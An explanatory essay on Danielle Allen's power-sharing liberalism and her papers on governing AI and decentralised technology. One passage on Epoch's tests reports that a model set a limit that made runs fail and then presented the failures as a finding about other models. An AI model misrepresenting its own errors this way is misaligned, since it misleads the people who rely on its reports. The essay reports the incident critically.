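# Danielle Allen's power-sharing liberalism and the governance of AI

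## The theory: political equality and shared power, 2004–2023

Power-sharing liberalism is the political philosopher Danielle Allen's name for a form of liberalism in which people's rights to take part in governing are as secure as their rights to be left alone. "Liberalism" here means only a commitment to government founded on individual rights, not a party or camp. Allen trained as a classicist, teaches at Harvard and once campaigned for governor of Massachusetts. She developed the theory over two decades and set it out in full in *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023). Since 2021 she and her co-authors have applied it to artificial intelligence.

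### Two kinds of liberty

Negative liberties are freedoms from interference in matters such as speech, worship and property. Positive liberties, as Allen uses the term, are freedoms to take part in governing, such as voting, standing for office and helping to shape a community's rules. The French writer Benjamin Constant drew the distinction in 1819, calling the first kind the liberty of the moderns and the second the liberty of the ancients. He preferred the modern kind, which protected commerce and private life. Isaiah Berlin gave them their current names in the 1950s. His "positive liberty" covered much more than politics, and Allen keeps only the political part.

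Allen argues that most liberals since Constant have neglected the positive liberties. In *Danielle Allen on the Enduring Relevance of the Constitution*, she pointed out to the political scientist Yascha Mounk that even Franklin Roosevelt's four freedoms (of speech, of worship, from want, from fear) include no right to share in decisions. By the late twentieth century, in her account, policy-makers relied on a blend of utilitarian economics, which aims at the greatest total welfare, and a "knockoff" of the philosopher John Rawls. They sought growth first, then redistribution through taxes. Participation seemed optional as long as experts delivered prosperity and left private freedoms alone. Allen thinks the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump came as such a surprise because the experts had watched incomes and paid little attention to who held power.

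Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) sets out two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and includes the "difference principle", under which inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. The first principle has priority, so a just society may not restrict basic liberties for the sake of economic growth. Rawls's list of these liberties begins with the right to vote and to hold public office, and in *Political Liberalism* he wrote that the ancient and modern liberties are "co-original and of equal weight".

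The charge therefore appears to fail, but Allen knows these passages and argues from narrower evidence. Rawls held that historical circumstances might justify a lesser political liberty but never the loss of liberty of conscience. In the revised edition he added that where a society cannot yet secure every liberty, "the more central ones should be realized first". Allen infers that what a theorist refuses to give up in bad conditions is what he really treats as fundamental.

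Some of the Rawls passages Allen quotes are weaker evidence than others. When Rawls calls a good sovereign who respects private rights "far preferable" to political liberty without them, he is stating a tenet of classical liberalism. When he compares citizens to passengers who trust their captain, he is illustrating John Stuart Mill's case for giving some people extra votes. The passages on unfavourable conditions are better evidence. Rawls allows equal liberty to be restricted when this is needed to raise "the quality of civilization" so that everyone can enjoy equal freedom later, and a government could use that to justify postponing elections in the name of development. Allen's charge therefore holds for societies that cannot secure all the liberties at once, but not for a working democracy, where Rawls does not allow votes to be sold for income. A review in Commonweal reports Allen as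 arguing that Rawls sacrifices political equality to redistribution, which is a stronger claim than her evidence supports. Much of the fault lies with readers who adopted the difference principle and forgot what Rawls ranks above it, which Allen herself calls an irony.

### From flourishing to a share in the rules

Allen's alternative starts from human flourishing. She describes herself as a "eudaemonist democratic pragmatist", meaning that she takes flourishing as the goal, thinks people can find out what it consists of only by deliberating together, and expects their answers to need correction.

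1. Justice consists of the forms of social organisation that people need in order to flourish.
2. Flourishing lives differ, but all of them depend on autonomy: human beings need to chart their own course.
3. Nobody charts a course alone. Laws, customs and the procedures of organisations constrain everyone.
4. A person can therefore be fully autonomous only by helping to make those constraints.
5. Helping to make them means having a real and equal opportunity for influence, which is political equality.
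6. Only democracy provides political equality, so justice requires democracy.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. An obvious objection to that step is that one vote among millions makes nobody the author of anything. Allen answers that authorship involves much more than voting in elections, because people also shape the rules they live under through associations, workplaces and culture.

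Allen's second argument, which needs no view about flourishing, is that the two sorts of liberty depend on each other, so taking away one endangers the other. Freedom of association, which looks like a private right, also has political uses. Religious dissenters in seventeenth-century England used their gatherings to challenge the king's authority as well as to worship, and the Chinese government restricts association today partly to keep political solidarity from forming.

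From this Allen concludes that both sets of liberties are "non-sacrificeable". She allows that they may collide, but holds that nobody may rank them in advance. A society must first look for ways to protect both, and only when it has exhausted these may it weigh one against the other in a particular case. Rawls also allowed small exchanges among liberties. He and Allen differ on which liberties give way when the exchange is large.

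The strongest objection in the scholarly reviews comes from political theorist Clarissa Hayward's (2023) review of *Justice by Means of Democracy*. Hayward finds Allen's account of flourishing plausible, but she finds other accounts plausible too and does not see how to decide between them. A traditional liberal could reply that some people live well by turning away from politics and toward religion, for example. Hayward has relatives who find politics so draining that taking part gets in the way of developing their capacities. Rawls had made a similar point against what he called civic humanism, the view that people find their highest good in political life.

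Allen can partly answer Hayward's objection. She told Mounk that she was not defending the romantic picture of "everybody participating all the time", and that representation may be enough if it works. This makes her ideal far less demanding, but the objection survives. Allen can still say that someone who flourishes without any wish to govern needs a secure share of power, because others will go on making rules that bind everyone. That is a good reason, but it is an instrumental one, since it values the share of power as protection. Hayward's relatives cast doubt on Allen's further claim that governing is good for people in itself. The case for equal political rights doesn't need that claim, but the case against Rawls, who valued political liberty mainly as a protection, is harder to make without it.

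### What political equality includes

Allen describes five facets of political equality, which she calls a "conceptual starter set". Voting rights and campaign finance are only part of what she means by the term.

The first facet is freedom from domination. Allen takes the idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora spends her days as she pleases, but only because her husband allows it. The second facet is equal access to the instruments of government, which means that a route to power open to one citizen should be open to every citizen with the proper qualifications. The third, "epistemic egalitarianism", means that public decisions should draw on what ordinary people know as well as on expertise. Allen's favourite example is from the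 pandemic, when officials told teachers to keep their classroom windows open. Some of the windows were nailed shut, but only the teachers knew this and nobody had asked them.

The fourth facet, reciprocity, covers the redress of grievances and a fair circulation of losses. Every political decision imposes a loss on someone, and equality has broken down when the same people keep bearing the losses. The last facet is co-ownership of political institutions. Citizens own legislatures, courts and offices in common, so Allen would rule out private prisons and no longer let the parties draw electoral districts.

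Much of this comes from her earlier books. *Talking to Strangers* (2004) developed the account of reciprocity, which she then called "political friendship", meaning habits by which citizens who are strangers avoid dominating one another and acknowledge each other's sacrifices. *Our Declaration* (2014), a close reading of the Declaration of Independence, found all five facets in that text. She says she chose these five because they anchor the ideal of equality in American democracy. A reader elsewhere could accept the whole argument from flourishing and still draw up a different list.

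The hope of joining experts and laypeople has drawn an objection from the localist right. *Liberalism, Postliberalism, and Localism* (2023), a sympathetic review in Front Porch Republic, points out that when Allen asks who will teach citizens to form ties across social divides, she turns to academic research, including management literature. Experts, whose role she had limited to advising, end up teaching citizens. This is a fair criticism of her chapter on civil society, but it doesn't apply to the windows example, where experts learn from laypeople.

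### Difference without domination

Allen's remaining principle starts from the paradox that protecting liberty can undermine it. If people are free to associate, they will marry, live and do business with others like themselves, and distinct groups will form. Groups tend to hoard opportunities for their own members, and in time one group may control another. Allen's solution, which she calls "difference without domination," is to accept social differences so long as they give no group or person control over another, whether or not they use it. Where differences do give such control, the public should change the rules.

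Segregation in the American South is her main example. Its defenders appealed to freedom of association. Rawls would reply that the system denied that same freedom to Black Americans, and Allen agrees. But she adds that even an equal freedom to associate is also a freedom to exclude, so a society has to monitor its effects over time. American housing law offers a small model of how to do this. A landlord who lives in a building of four or fewer units may choose tenants on grounds that the law forbids to larger landlords. This "Mrs. Murphy" exemption permits difference up to about the point where it might become domination.

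The same test applies to the economy. Under the difference principle, a widening gap between managers and workers can be just if the poorest gain. Allen asks whether the gap also leaves people unable to act as citizens. She would look at how firms treat their workers, whether wealth buys political influence, how equal incomes are before taxes, and whether the experts who steer the economy are accountable to anyone. Welfare payments that create disempowering dependence would fail her test even if they raised incomes. Her programme includes good jobs, affordable health care, and what the Harvard Gazette's *Danielle Allen thinks our democracy needs renovation* (2023) calls "work-life-civic balance". Housing is among her top priorities, because people without a stable home can do little else.

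Two reviewers raise practical concerns. John Davenport (2024), in his review of *Justice by Means of Democracy*, wants firmer principles for distributing wealth and notes that preventing domination will mean limiting some negative liberties, such as through compulsory saving. The legal scholar Glen Staszewski, in *Justice by Means of the Administrative State*, objects that Allen relies too much on healthy legislatures, which the United States does not have. He would rely on regulatory agencies, since the law already requires them to invite public comment and give reasons for their rules. But he concedes that business interests and other organised groups dominate the comments in practice.

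### Who has the time?

That concession leads to the most practical difficulty for any theory of shared power, which is that participation takes time. Mounk raised this with Allen in *Danielle Allen on Why Technocratic Liberalism Failed*, drawing on "A Day in the Life of a Socialist Citizen", an essay the political theorist Michael Walzer published in the 1960s. Marx had imagined a free person who hunts, fishes and writes criticism in a single day. Walzer joked, in Mounk's retelling, that under participatory democracy this person would spend the morning issuing fishing licences, the afternoon on the hunting commission and the evening quarrelling on a literary prize committee. The people who turn up to such meetings tend to have money, education and free time, so more participation may give more power to those who already have plenty. Mounk gives the example of expensive American cities, where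 neighbours use hearings and environmental reviews to block new homes.

Allen accepts the facts but blames institutional design. She says a good institution must serve several values at once, among them inclusion and "energy", Alexander Hamilton's word for a government's capacity to act. She argues that reformers in the 1990s and 2000s added participatory procedures without asking whether anyone could still reach a decision. She had made the same case earlier against writers who want experts to get things built and who see wide consultation as an obstacle. In *Introducing Power-sharing Liberalism*, Allen (2022) denies that there is any necessary trade-off between inclusion and energy, arguing that representation is pointless if it is ineffective or leaves people out.

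Her example of a better tool is quadratic voting, which the Colorado legislature has used to set priorities. Each member gets a budget of points, say 100, and uses *n*² of them to cast *n* votes on one item. A member could use all 100 points to cast ten votes for a single bill or one vote for each of a hundred bills. The method shows how strongly members care about each item and lets a minority win on what matters most to it, but it doesn't change who takes part in the decision.

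For housing she has a different remedy, moving the decision to another level of government. Suppose a suburb of 20,000 people, in a region of a million, is considering a plan for 500 flats beside its railway station. The residents will get the building noise, the traffic and the fuller classrooms. Most of the benefits, in lower rents and shorter commutes, will go to people elsewhere in the region, who have no vote in the suburb. The suburb holds a well-attended hearing and rejects the plan. Every other suburb does the same for the same reasons, and the region ends up without the homes that most of its people may want. No single hearing was undemocratic, but in Allen's terms each decision was made at the wrong jurisdictional level, because the people who decided were a small part of the people affected. If a regional body set how many homes each suburb must allow, and the suburb then chose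 the sites, there could be as much participation as before, from a more representative group of the people affected.

This answers the housing part of Mounk's objection better than the part about time, because people with free evenings will also fill the regional hearing. Allen suggests that employers could give staff election day off, or let someone elected to municipal office work three-quarters time for three years without losing the job. She named no region where these changes have worked, and said her research groups were still comparing designs. Regional control also carries a risk, since a majority that can overrule a rich suburb can overrule a poor neighbourhood too. Allen's book addresses this by pairing energy with "republican safety", meaning protection for minorities against arbitrary treatment, but it leaves experiments to determine how much of each a housing authority needs.

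Political scientists call an arrangement polycentric when, as here, region and suburb each hold real powers. The article *Polycentricity* defines polycentric governance as a system of many decision centres with limited and autonomous powers under an overarching set of rules. It differs from ordinary decentralisation, in which a central authority lends out power that it can take back. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom made the idea central to the study of government, and Elinor Ostrom used it in her work on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures.

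Allen lists Elinor Ostrom's work in the bibliography of her 2023 book, but she does not use the word "polycentric" in the chapters that lay out her theory. The term she coins there, "polypolitanism", refers instead to the several political communities one person can belong to, each offering a way to be heard. "Polycentric" is therefore a reader's description of the theory. It fits her wish that no one should be able to say who finally holds power, but it fits her economics less well because she wants the national legislature to steer the economy.

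### The iron law of oligarchy

Even when the power to make a decision is well placed, it does not stay that way. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels, who had studied Europe's socialist parties, argued that every large organisation ends up under the control of a few, however democratic its aims. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. Allen told Mounk that she thinks the law is correct, and the history of American primary elections shows why. Reformers introduced primaries to take the choice of candidates away from party bosses, and for a time they succeeded. Then politicians drew safe districts and fewer people voted in primaries, which left a small bloc in control. By Mounk's figures, five to eight percent of people now take part in a congressional primary, and they are angrier and more extreme than the average voter.

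Michels drew a pessimistic conclusion from the iron law, but Allen infers that democracy has no finished state and that citizens must renovate their institutions "every couple of generations". Her inference assumes that people can undo a capture once it has happened, which the iron law does not establish. The primaries support her assumption, since reformers did break the bosses' hold. A harder problem is that changing a captured system usually requires the votes of legislators who owe their seats to it. Voters in some American states can bypass those legislators. Future Hindsight's *Power Sharing Liberalism* (2024), a summary of an interview with Allen, points to ballot measures, which let voters adopt open primaries or ranked-choice voting themselves.

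## The first AI papers, 2021–2023

Allen was running Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics when her first papers on AI appeared. The centre's page *Danielle Allen* gives her term as 2015–2023, though some biographies still call her its director. The political theorist Eric Beerbohm succeeded her in mid-2023, as Harvard's *Beerbohm appointed director of Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics* announced. Her AI work moved to the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation at the Harvard Kennedy School. According to the lab's *Technology & Democracy* page, this work centres on GETTING-Plurality, a research network that links philosophers, social scientists, lawyers and technologists and starts from "the plural nature of human intelligence".

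Allen's theory was the basis for the Safra Center's AI work from 2021 to 2023. The two main papers came out through the Justice, Health, and Democracy Impact Initiative, which she had set up at the center. The 2021 paper criticised the goals of the leading AI companies, and the 2023 paper derived a set of values for new technology from power-sharing liberalism.

### "Actually existing AI"

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) has seven authors, including Allen, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Glen Weyl, and the AI scholar Kate Crawford. They criticize "actually existing AI", by which they mean AI as companies fund and build it, together with the vision that guides the companies. The term is adapted from "actually existing socialism", which contrasts socialism in practice with the ideal. One example of the vision is the reference in OpenAI's mission statement to "highly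 autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The paper finds three commitments in such statements: machines should match and then surpass people, they should do so without human help, and a small group of engineers should direct the money and the decisions. It treats the third as a consequence of the first two, not a goal of the companies. It objects to using deep learning to surpass human abilities as fast as possible, but not to deep learning itself.

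The authors argue that this vision misunderstands intelligence, is unproductive, and concentrates power in an engineering elite. They present these claims as a single case, but each has its own evidence, and AI progress since 2021 has affected each one differently.

### Is intelligence social?

The paper holds that intelligence belongs mainly to groups and cultures, and only secondarily to individuals. As historical evidence, it cites the very slow technical progress of anatomically modern humans before they had institutions for communicating and remembering together. It also makes a computational argument that most ambitious goals are too complex for any one system to work out completely, so a system that can consult others will usually do better than one that works alone.

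The authors also reject the idea of intelligence as a single quantity. Computer scientists sometimes defend this idea with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that one general-purpose machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. But the thesis allows unlimited time, and when time is short, a design that is excellent at one task may be hopeless at another. The authors instead propose plurality, the view that intelligence takes many forms, human and machine, and that technology should help them work together.

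This fits Allen's belief that public decisions need the knowledge of ordinary people, such as the teachers who knew which windows were nailed shut. But the paper cites none of her writings, and the arguments here come from anthropology, economics and computer science.

Progress since then has gone against the paper's doubts about generality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that a single model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and achieved leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity and computer use. Its abilities are still somewhat uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability but 164 on the one for software, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Gaps that small give little support to the idea that intelligence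 comes in fundamentally different kinds.

The social part of the claim has held up better. Today's models learn from an enormous record of human writing, so they depend on collective memory much as the paper says people do. The paper was right about where intelligence comes from, but it wrongly inferred that autonomy was an implausible technical goal. Models depend on collective memory mostly in training, and once trained they can work alone for long periods.

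They also objected to autonomy on safety grounds, and this objection does not depend on what machines can do. Under Goodhart's law, a system that pursues a numerical target hard enough will meet it without achieving the purpose behind it. Social media companies trained their systems to maximise clicks, which were a poor measure even of long-term profit, let alone of what users wanted. The paper therefore favours systems that have limited goals and keep consulting people. It notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a similar proposal, for machines that stay uncertain about their goals and check with humans. It argues that his proposal already gives up much of the ideal of autonomy.

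### Does competing with people pay?

The economic argument is largely Acemoglu's. He and Pascual Restrepo argue that technology displaces workers when machines take over their tasks and reinstates them when it creates new tasks that people do better. In the United States, the two effects roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. In the following decades, displacement sped up, reinstatement slowed, and workers' share fell. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality to automation.

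Siddarth and colleagues concede that this automation owed more to robotics than to the tools people now call AI, so the figures support their case only by analogy. They argue more directly that human-level performance is the worst target. For example, a translation program that is much worse than a human translator serves as a better dictionary and helps the translator work faster. Once the program is about as good as she is, the agency can replace her to save a little money. Customers gain almost nothing, and she loses a job that was worth more to her than the saving is to the agency. If the program later becomes far better than any human, customers gain a great deal and no more jobs are lost, because those jobs are already gone.

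The paper's model of good practice is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this task, and the results gave medical researchers more information to use.

If "unproductive" means that the race for human-level AI would yield little of value, the claim has proved wrong. OpenAI says Astra has helped solve long-open problems in mathematics. It also reports that Astra scores higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer use, in about half the time.

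Results on ordinary office work are more mixed. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it applies to staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

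A month later, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Again none met the staff standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's general index of ability. A high score on a general scale therefore does not guarantee acceptable work, which gives some support to the paper's doubts about measuring intelligence as a single quantity.

The shortfall may not last. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because a model could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of paid freelance projects AI can complete acceptably has risen from 2.5 to 15.8 percent.

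None of these tests measures wages or counts new jobs, so they don't settle Acemoglu's main point. A very capable machine can still do more to replace workers than to help them. If Epoch's staff spend the time saved by automated charts on harder research, that is the partnership the paper recommends, but the same automation could let an employer hire fewer people.

### Who holds the power?

The argument about power starts from how AI companies measure success. If a system is considered more impressive the less it depends on people, a company does best to put as much money as possible into the machine and involve as few people as possible in making it. The paper's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, developed with a billion dollars from Microsoft and a staff of about 150. By the paper's calculation, Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had roughly as much investment per employee in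 1975. The comparison is weak because Gosplan allocated the investment of a whole country, while OpenAI was one company among many.

The comparison with Soviet planning reflects Weyl's earlier work, including his 2019 essay "Why I Am Not a Technocrat", which the paper cites. Central planners never know enough about local conditions, so they pursue narrow targets and do great damage. The authors expect the same from a small group of engineers, and they rewrite OpenAI's mission as a promise that "universal central planning" will benefit everyone.

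Another of the paper's arguments is much closer to Allen's own thinking. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed sharing the gains from AI through cash payments or similar schemes. The paper supports redistribution but argues that such promises are not credible from companies that do little to share power while they build the technology. Allen had made the same complaint about economists who put growth first and redistribution second.

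Weyl's argument about power depends on the claim about productivity, because in his account central planning is harmful largely because it works badly, but Allen's argument does not. If AI had turned out to be useless, investors would have lost interest and the companies would have lost their influence. A company whose models can write software and prove theorems has something that governments and other businesses need, so the progress that weakens the claim about productivity makes Allen's worry about power more serious. Good results would not remove that worry either, since Allen counts Ibsen's Nora as dominated even though she lived comfortably.

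A better test of the claim is how quickly others catch up. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, performs about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. That lead is short, which counts against the idea of a permanent monopoly. Open models also remove one kind of arbitrary control, since a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. But downloading a model gives nobody a say in what its developer builds next, and Allen uses "positive liberty" to mean a share in such decisions.

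### Digital plurality

Siddarth and colleagues propose complementarity, participation and mutualism in place of competition, autonomy and centralisation. They argue that technology should add to what people can do, let them help choose its goals, and grow from many projects that build on one another.

They find a long tradition of such work. J. C. R. Licklider wrote about "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960 and later funded the network that became the internet. In 1968 Douglas Engelbart, who wanted computers to strengthen people's collective intellect, demonstrated the mouse and on-screen windows. Later examples include Wikipedia, the bird-recording project eBird and Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation. The paper calls for companies to pay people for the data that models learn from, and to report how each technology affects the distribution of wealth and power.

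They admit that they have no overall measure of the value these projects have produced. Google and the early social networks are also part of the history of these projects, and they grew into some of the centralised companies the paper complains about, as Michels's iron law would predict. A decentralised beginning doesn't prevent this unless somebody monitors who gains control, which the 2023 paper tries to provide for.

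### Five values for new technology

*Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies* (Allen, Frankel and colleagues, 2023) discusses systems designed to spread digital power more widely. Its main examples are blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner controls the record, and social networks that run on independent servers. Weyl and Siddarth were again co-authors. A later brief, *Putting Flourishing First*, calls the paper the "foundational white paper" of GETTING-Plurality.

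The authors think such technologies may bring about a "constitutional moment", a change in society deep enough to unsettle political institutions even if no one amends a constitution. Social media had already brought one about. America's founders expected distance to keep people with extreme views apart and make them work through elected representatives, but social media removed that distance. AI adds to the pressure by making identity papers and property titles easy to forge, which increases the need for digital proof.

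Nobody can predict where such changes will lead, so the paper proposes a way to run experiments. The approach is based on "prudent vigilance", an idea from a 2010 presidential commission on synthetic biology, which looked for a middle course between halting research until it is proven safe and allowing it until it is proven harmful. Under this approach, developers should state their goals, set up a body to oversee the experiment, publish what went wrong as well as what worked, and accept democratic oversight.

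The paper uses power-sharing liberalism, which it names and defends, as the standard for judging the results. It derives five values from the theory and matches each with something blockchain developers already say they want.

| Value | What developers promise | Where the promise falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Non-domination | "Trustlessness": nobody has to rely on another's good faith | Fraud and exploitation can continue outside the ledger |
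| Self-determination of individuals and communities | Users control their own data and identity | People short of money may have to sell their privacy |
| Egalitarian pluralism, or equal standing for different ways of life | Decentralisation | Intermediary companies can still hold great power |
| Capacity to coordinate across social divides | Dealing directly, without middlemen | Powerful groups can coordinate against everyone else |
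| Collective ownership of what shared government needs | Joint ownership of digital assets | Wealthy holders may end up with most of the assets |

Non-domination and collective ownership come directly from Allen's five facets of political equality, and the emphasis on ties across social divides comes from her earlier essay on the "connected society". The rule for conflicts between values also draws on her earlier work, in this case her treatment of the two kinds of liberty. Developers must first look for a design that serves all five values, and may discuss trade-offs only after that.

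### An organisation run by tokens

The paper applies the values to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups that hold money in common and make decisions through rules written in software on a blockchain. Members usually vote with digital tokens, and those with more tokens get more votes.

Suppose a thousand people pool their savings in a DAO to pay for free software, and an investor then buys 51 percent of the tokens. The investor can now vote to send the whole fund to himself. Company law has protections against this, such as the duties directors owe to shareholders, but many DAOs have none. By the developers' standard the organisation is still decentralised, because thousands of computers keep the ledger and no bank can block a payment. But it fails by the five values, because one member dominates the rest and they have lost control of what they own together.

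Allen and colleagues call voting by coin "a recipe for runaway plutocracy". They suggest trying tokens that holders cannot sell, reputation scores, and other voting methods, including the quadratic voting that Colorado's legislators have used. Much of this is related to Weyl's work on digital identity and on quadratic funding, a similar way of paying for public goods.

Quadratic voting needs a reliable way to tell people apart. An investor who spends 10,000 points from one account gets 100 votes. If he splits the points evenly among 100 fake accounts, each gets ten votes, for a total of 1,000. A DAO that wants fair votes must therefore check who its members are. The paper warns that identity systems can expose private data, shut people out or help a government persecute a minority.

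The five values omit reciprocity, the facet of political equality in Allen's theory that concerns whether the same people keep bearing the losses. This matters because the paper argues for a duty to experiment, and experiments with blockchains had already been costly. By the Federal Trade Commission's count, which the paper cites, over 46,000 people lost more than $1 billion to cryptocurrency scams between January 2021 and March 2022. The paper does propose a body to settle disputes when the largest blockchain systems affect some groups worse than others, but it doesn't specify whether that body should be a public authority or who would give it the power to enforce its decisions.

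## The governance roadmap, 2024–January 2025

In January 2024, Allen and her co-authors addressed which public bodies should govern AI and what powers those bodies should have, in an essay on the dangers of generative AI and a policy plan from the Allen Lab. Her papers of 2021 and 2023 hadn't settled these questions.

### Collapse and singularity

In their essay *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (2024), Allen and Glen Weyl, who leads research projects at Microsoft, argue that models such as GPT-4 threaten democracies in two ways. The first, "collapse", is the breakdown of the information that democracy relies on, such as proof of who is a citizen. The second, "singularity", is the build-up of what they call "democratically unaccountable power (both public and private)". They take the second term from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who used it for a point at which technology advances too fast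 for anyone to control.

An honest election needs an accurate voter roll, so officials must be able to tell citizens from impostors. They can check what people are (a fingerprint), what they have (a passport) or what they know (a secret). Generative models do little to weaken fingerprint checks, but they can help forge documents, as the 2023 paper had warned, and they make secrets easier to guess. Allen and Weyl fear that models will let any fraudster deduce personal details, such as the name of someone's primary school, at low cost. The American Social Security number is an easy target. The government created it to run a single programme, but it became the usual proof of identity, and people have given it out so often that it is hardly a secret.

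Easier detective work would also help governments watch their opponents, who need privacy to organise. Personalised content could leave citizens with few facts in common. Allen and Weyl cite Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which the lower classes receive entertaining digital content that leaves them unable to act together, while the ruling elite all read the same printed newspaper.

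Their main evidence for singularity is the small number of people who build the most advanced models. They calculate that OpenAI's budget was similar in real terms to that of the Manhattan Project, which had over a thousand times as many staff. The Manhattan Project had one aim, to build the atomic bomb, and then ended, whereas OpenAI wants its technology in most of the economy. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is fairer than the one with Soviet planning in *How AI Fails Us*, but staff numbers are a poor measure of accountability. The Manhattan Project was secret, and few of its employees had any say in what it did.

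The obvious remedy for either danger makes the other worse. If democracies slow AI down or regulate it heavily, a few large companies may end up controlling it, and autocracies may take the lead. If developers release open-source models, power spreads, but so do tools for deception. Autocracies have an easier task because concentrated power doesn't threaten them.

Allen and Weyl's proposed solution is "mobilization", which means using AI and modern cryptography to strengthen democratic institutions. A "zero-knowledge proof", for example, lets people prove that they are old enough to vote without revealing anything else about themselves. The Taiwanese platform vTaiwan collects short statements on a disputed policy, groups participants by how they rate the statements, and identifies those that opposing groups both accept. The AI company Anthropic used a similar tool, Pol.is, to let members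 of the public help write the principles for a version of its model Claude, which then showed less bias against disabled people. Allen and Weyl admit that such tools are immature and rely on users acting in good faith. Anthropic also chose to hold the exercise and could have ignored the result, so by Allen's standard the exercise was closer to consultation than to shared power.

### Four propositions

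*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024), a preprint with six authors, sets out the policy plan in 16 recommendations. The journal *AI and Ethics* published a later version (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) with 17 recommendations and a seventh author, Omoaholo Omoakhalen. The abstract of the published version also makes a bolder case for the theory, presenting power-sharing liberalism as humanity's "best chance" of getting the benefits of AI while avoiding its dangers.

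The plan rests on four propositions:

1. The proper purpose of technology is human flourishing.
2. People need individual autonomy in order to flourish.
3. Autonomy depends on the values of democratic governance.
4. It also depends on the material bases of empowerment.

The middle two propositions restate Allen's argument for political equality. In the first, Allen and colleagues add that consumer demand may be enough to justify a low-risk technology but cannot justify a dangerous one. The last, on work, takes up the call in *How AI Fails Us* for technology that adds to what people can do. They argue that workers should stay in the productive economy, because people who receive an income without taking part in production may gain prosperity but lose power.

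The roadmap compares this framework with the rules emerging in China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States. It argues that the democracies' rules mainly protect negative liberties, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and barely address people's rights to take part in governing. This is a real gap, but the test of flourishing is much harder to apply than a privacy rule. Clarissa Hayward had asked how to choose between rival accounts of the good life, and her question matters more when a regulator might enforce one of them.

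### Judges and bail predictions

The Roadmap's most useful idea is its distinction between two sources of harm. A capabilities risk comes from what an AI system does, and an interaction risk comes from how the system combines with social institutions. Allen and colleagues illustrate both with software that predicts which defendants a court can safely release on bail. The capabilities risk is that software trained on data that reflect racial bias will reinforce that bias through its predictions. The interaction risk is that as judges rely on the software and hand over more of their decisions to it, the public may lose faith in the courts and the courts themselves may grow weaker.

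If engineers removed the racial bias completely, the capabilities risk would disappear, but judges would have a better reason to defer to the software, so the interaction risk might grow. No test of the software alone would reveal this, because the harm develops in courtrooms over several years. The best remedy might be a procedural rule, such as requiring judges to write down their reasons before they see the prediction. Allen and colleagues therefore want regulators to work with experts in each field and to ask whether to restrict the technology or act in some other way.

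The roadmap's list of interaction risks is very broad, including job losses, uncertain copyright, conflict between great powers over computer chips, and working conditions in mines. Some of these harms come from making AI systems, not from their interaction with institutions. The list is also unranked, so an official could use it to check for neglected problems, but not to decide which to tackle first.

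### Six tasks for government

The Roadmap divides AI governance into six tasks. One is to block and mitigate harm, which Allen and colleagues propose to do by having existing agencies enforce existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection. The agencies would hire staff who understand AI, and a new regulatory body would coordinate the agencies' work. Makers of low-risk products could seek a certificate from an industry board, and the new body would audit the board's catalogue.

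Allen and her coauthors build on the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. They argue, however, that it neglects harms from producing AI, fails to ban some dangerous uses of facial recognition, and has no strategy for new harms from more powerful systems. They took their description of the covered uses from the 2021 draft. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU was rushing in 2023 to modify the act to address generative models, so the last criticism fits the draft better than the final law.

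The second task is to detect "emergent capabilities", which are abilities that appear as models become more powerful, and to keep them under human control. The regulator would license laboratories whose research is likely to produce such abilities. Licensed labs would have to evaluate their models continuously, from training through release, and meet set criteria before deploying them. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security would run their own tests, which would require publicly owned computing power so that the government did not depend on the companies it was examining.

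The roadmap recommends several defenses against criminals and hostile states, including tools that show where a video or image came from, information sharing between countries, and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also proposes a global accord that would ban the first use of generative models against civilians or digital infrastructure and the unregulated release of models as open source. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets global policy on money laundering, is one template for the international body.

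The next two tasks concern public investment. Governments should fund research into uses of AI that markets may neglect, such as personalised education, translation for public services and drug development. Universities with many science and engineering graduates should expect those graduates to spend part of their careers in national service. AI teams in public agencies should always include people trained in ethics.

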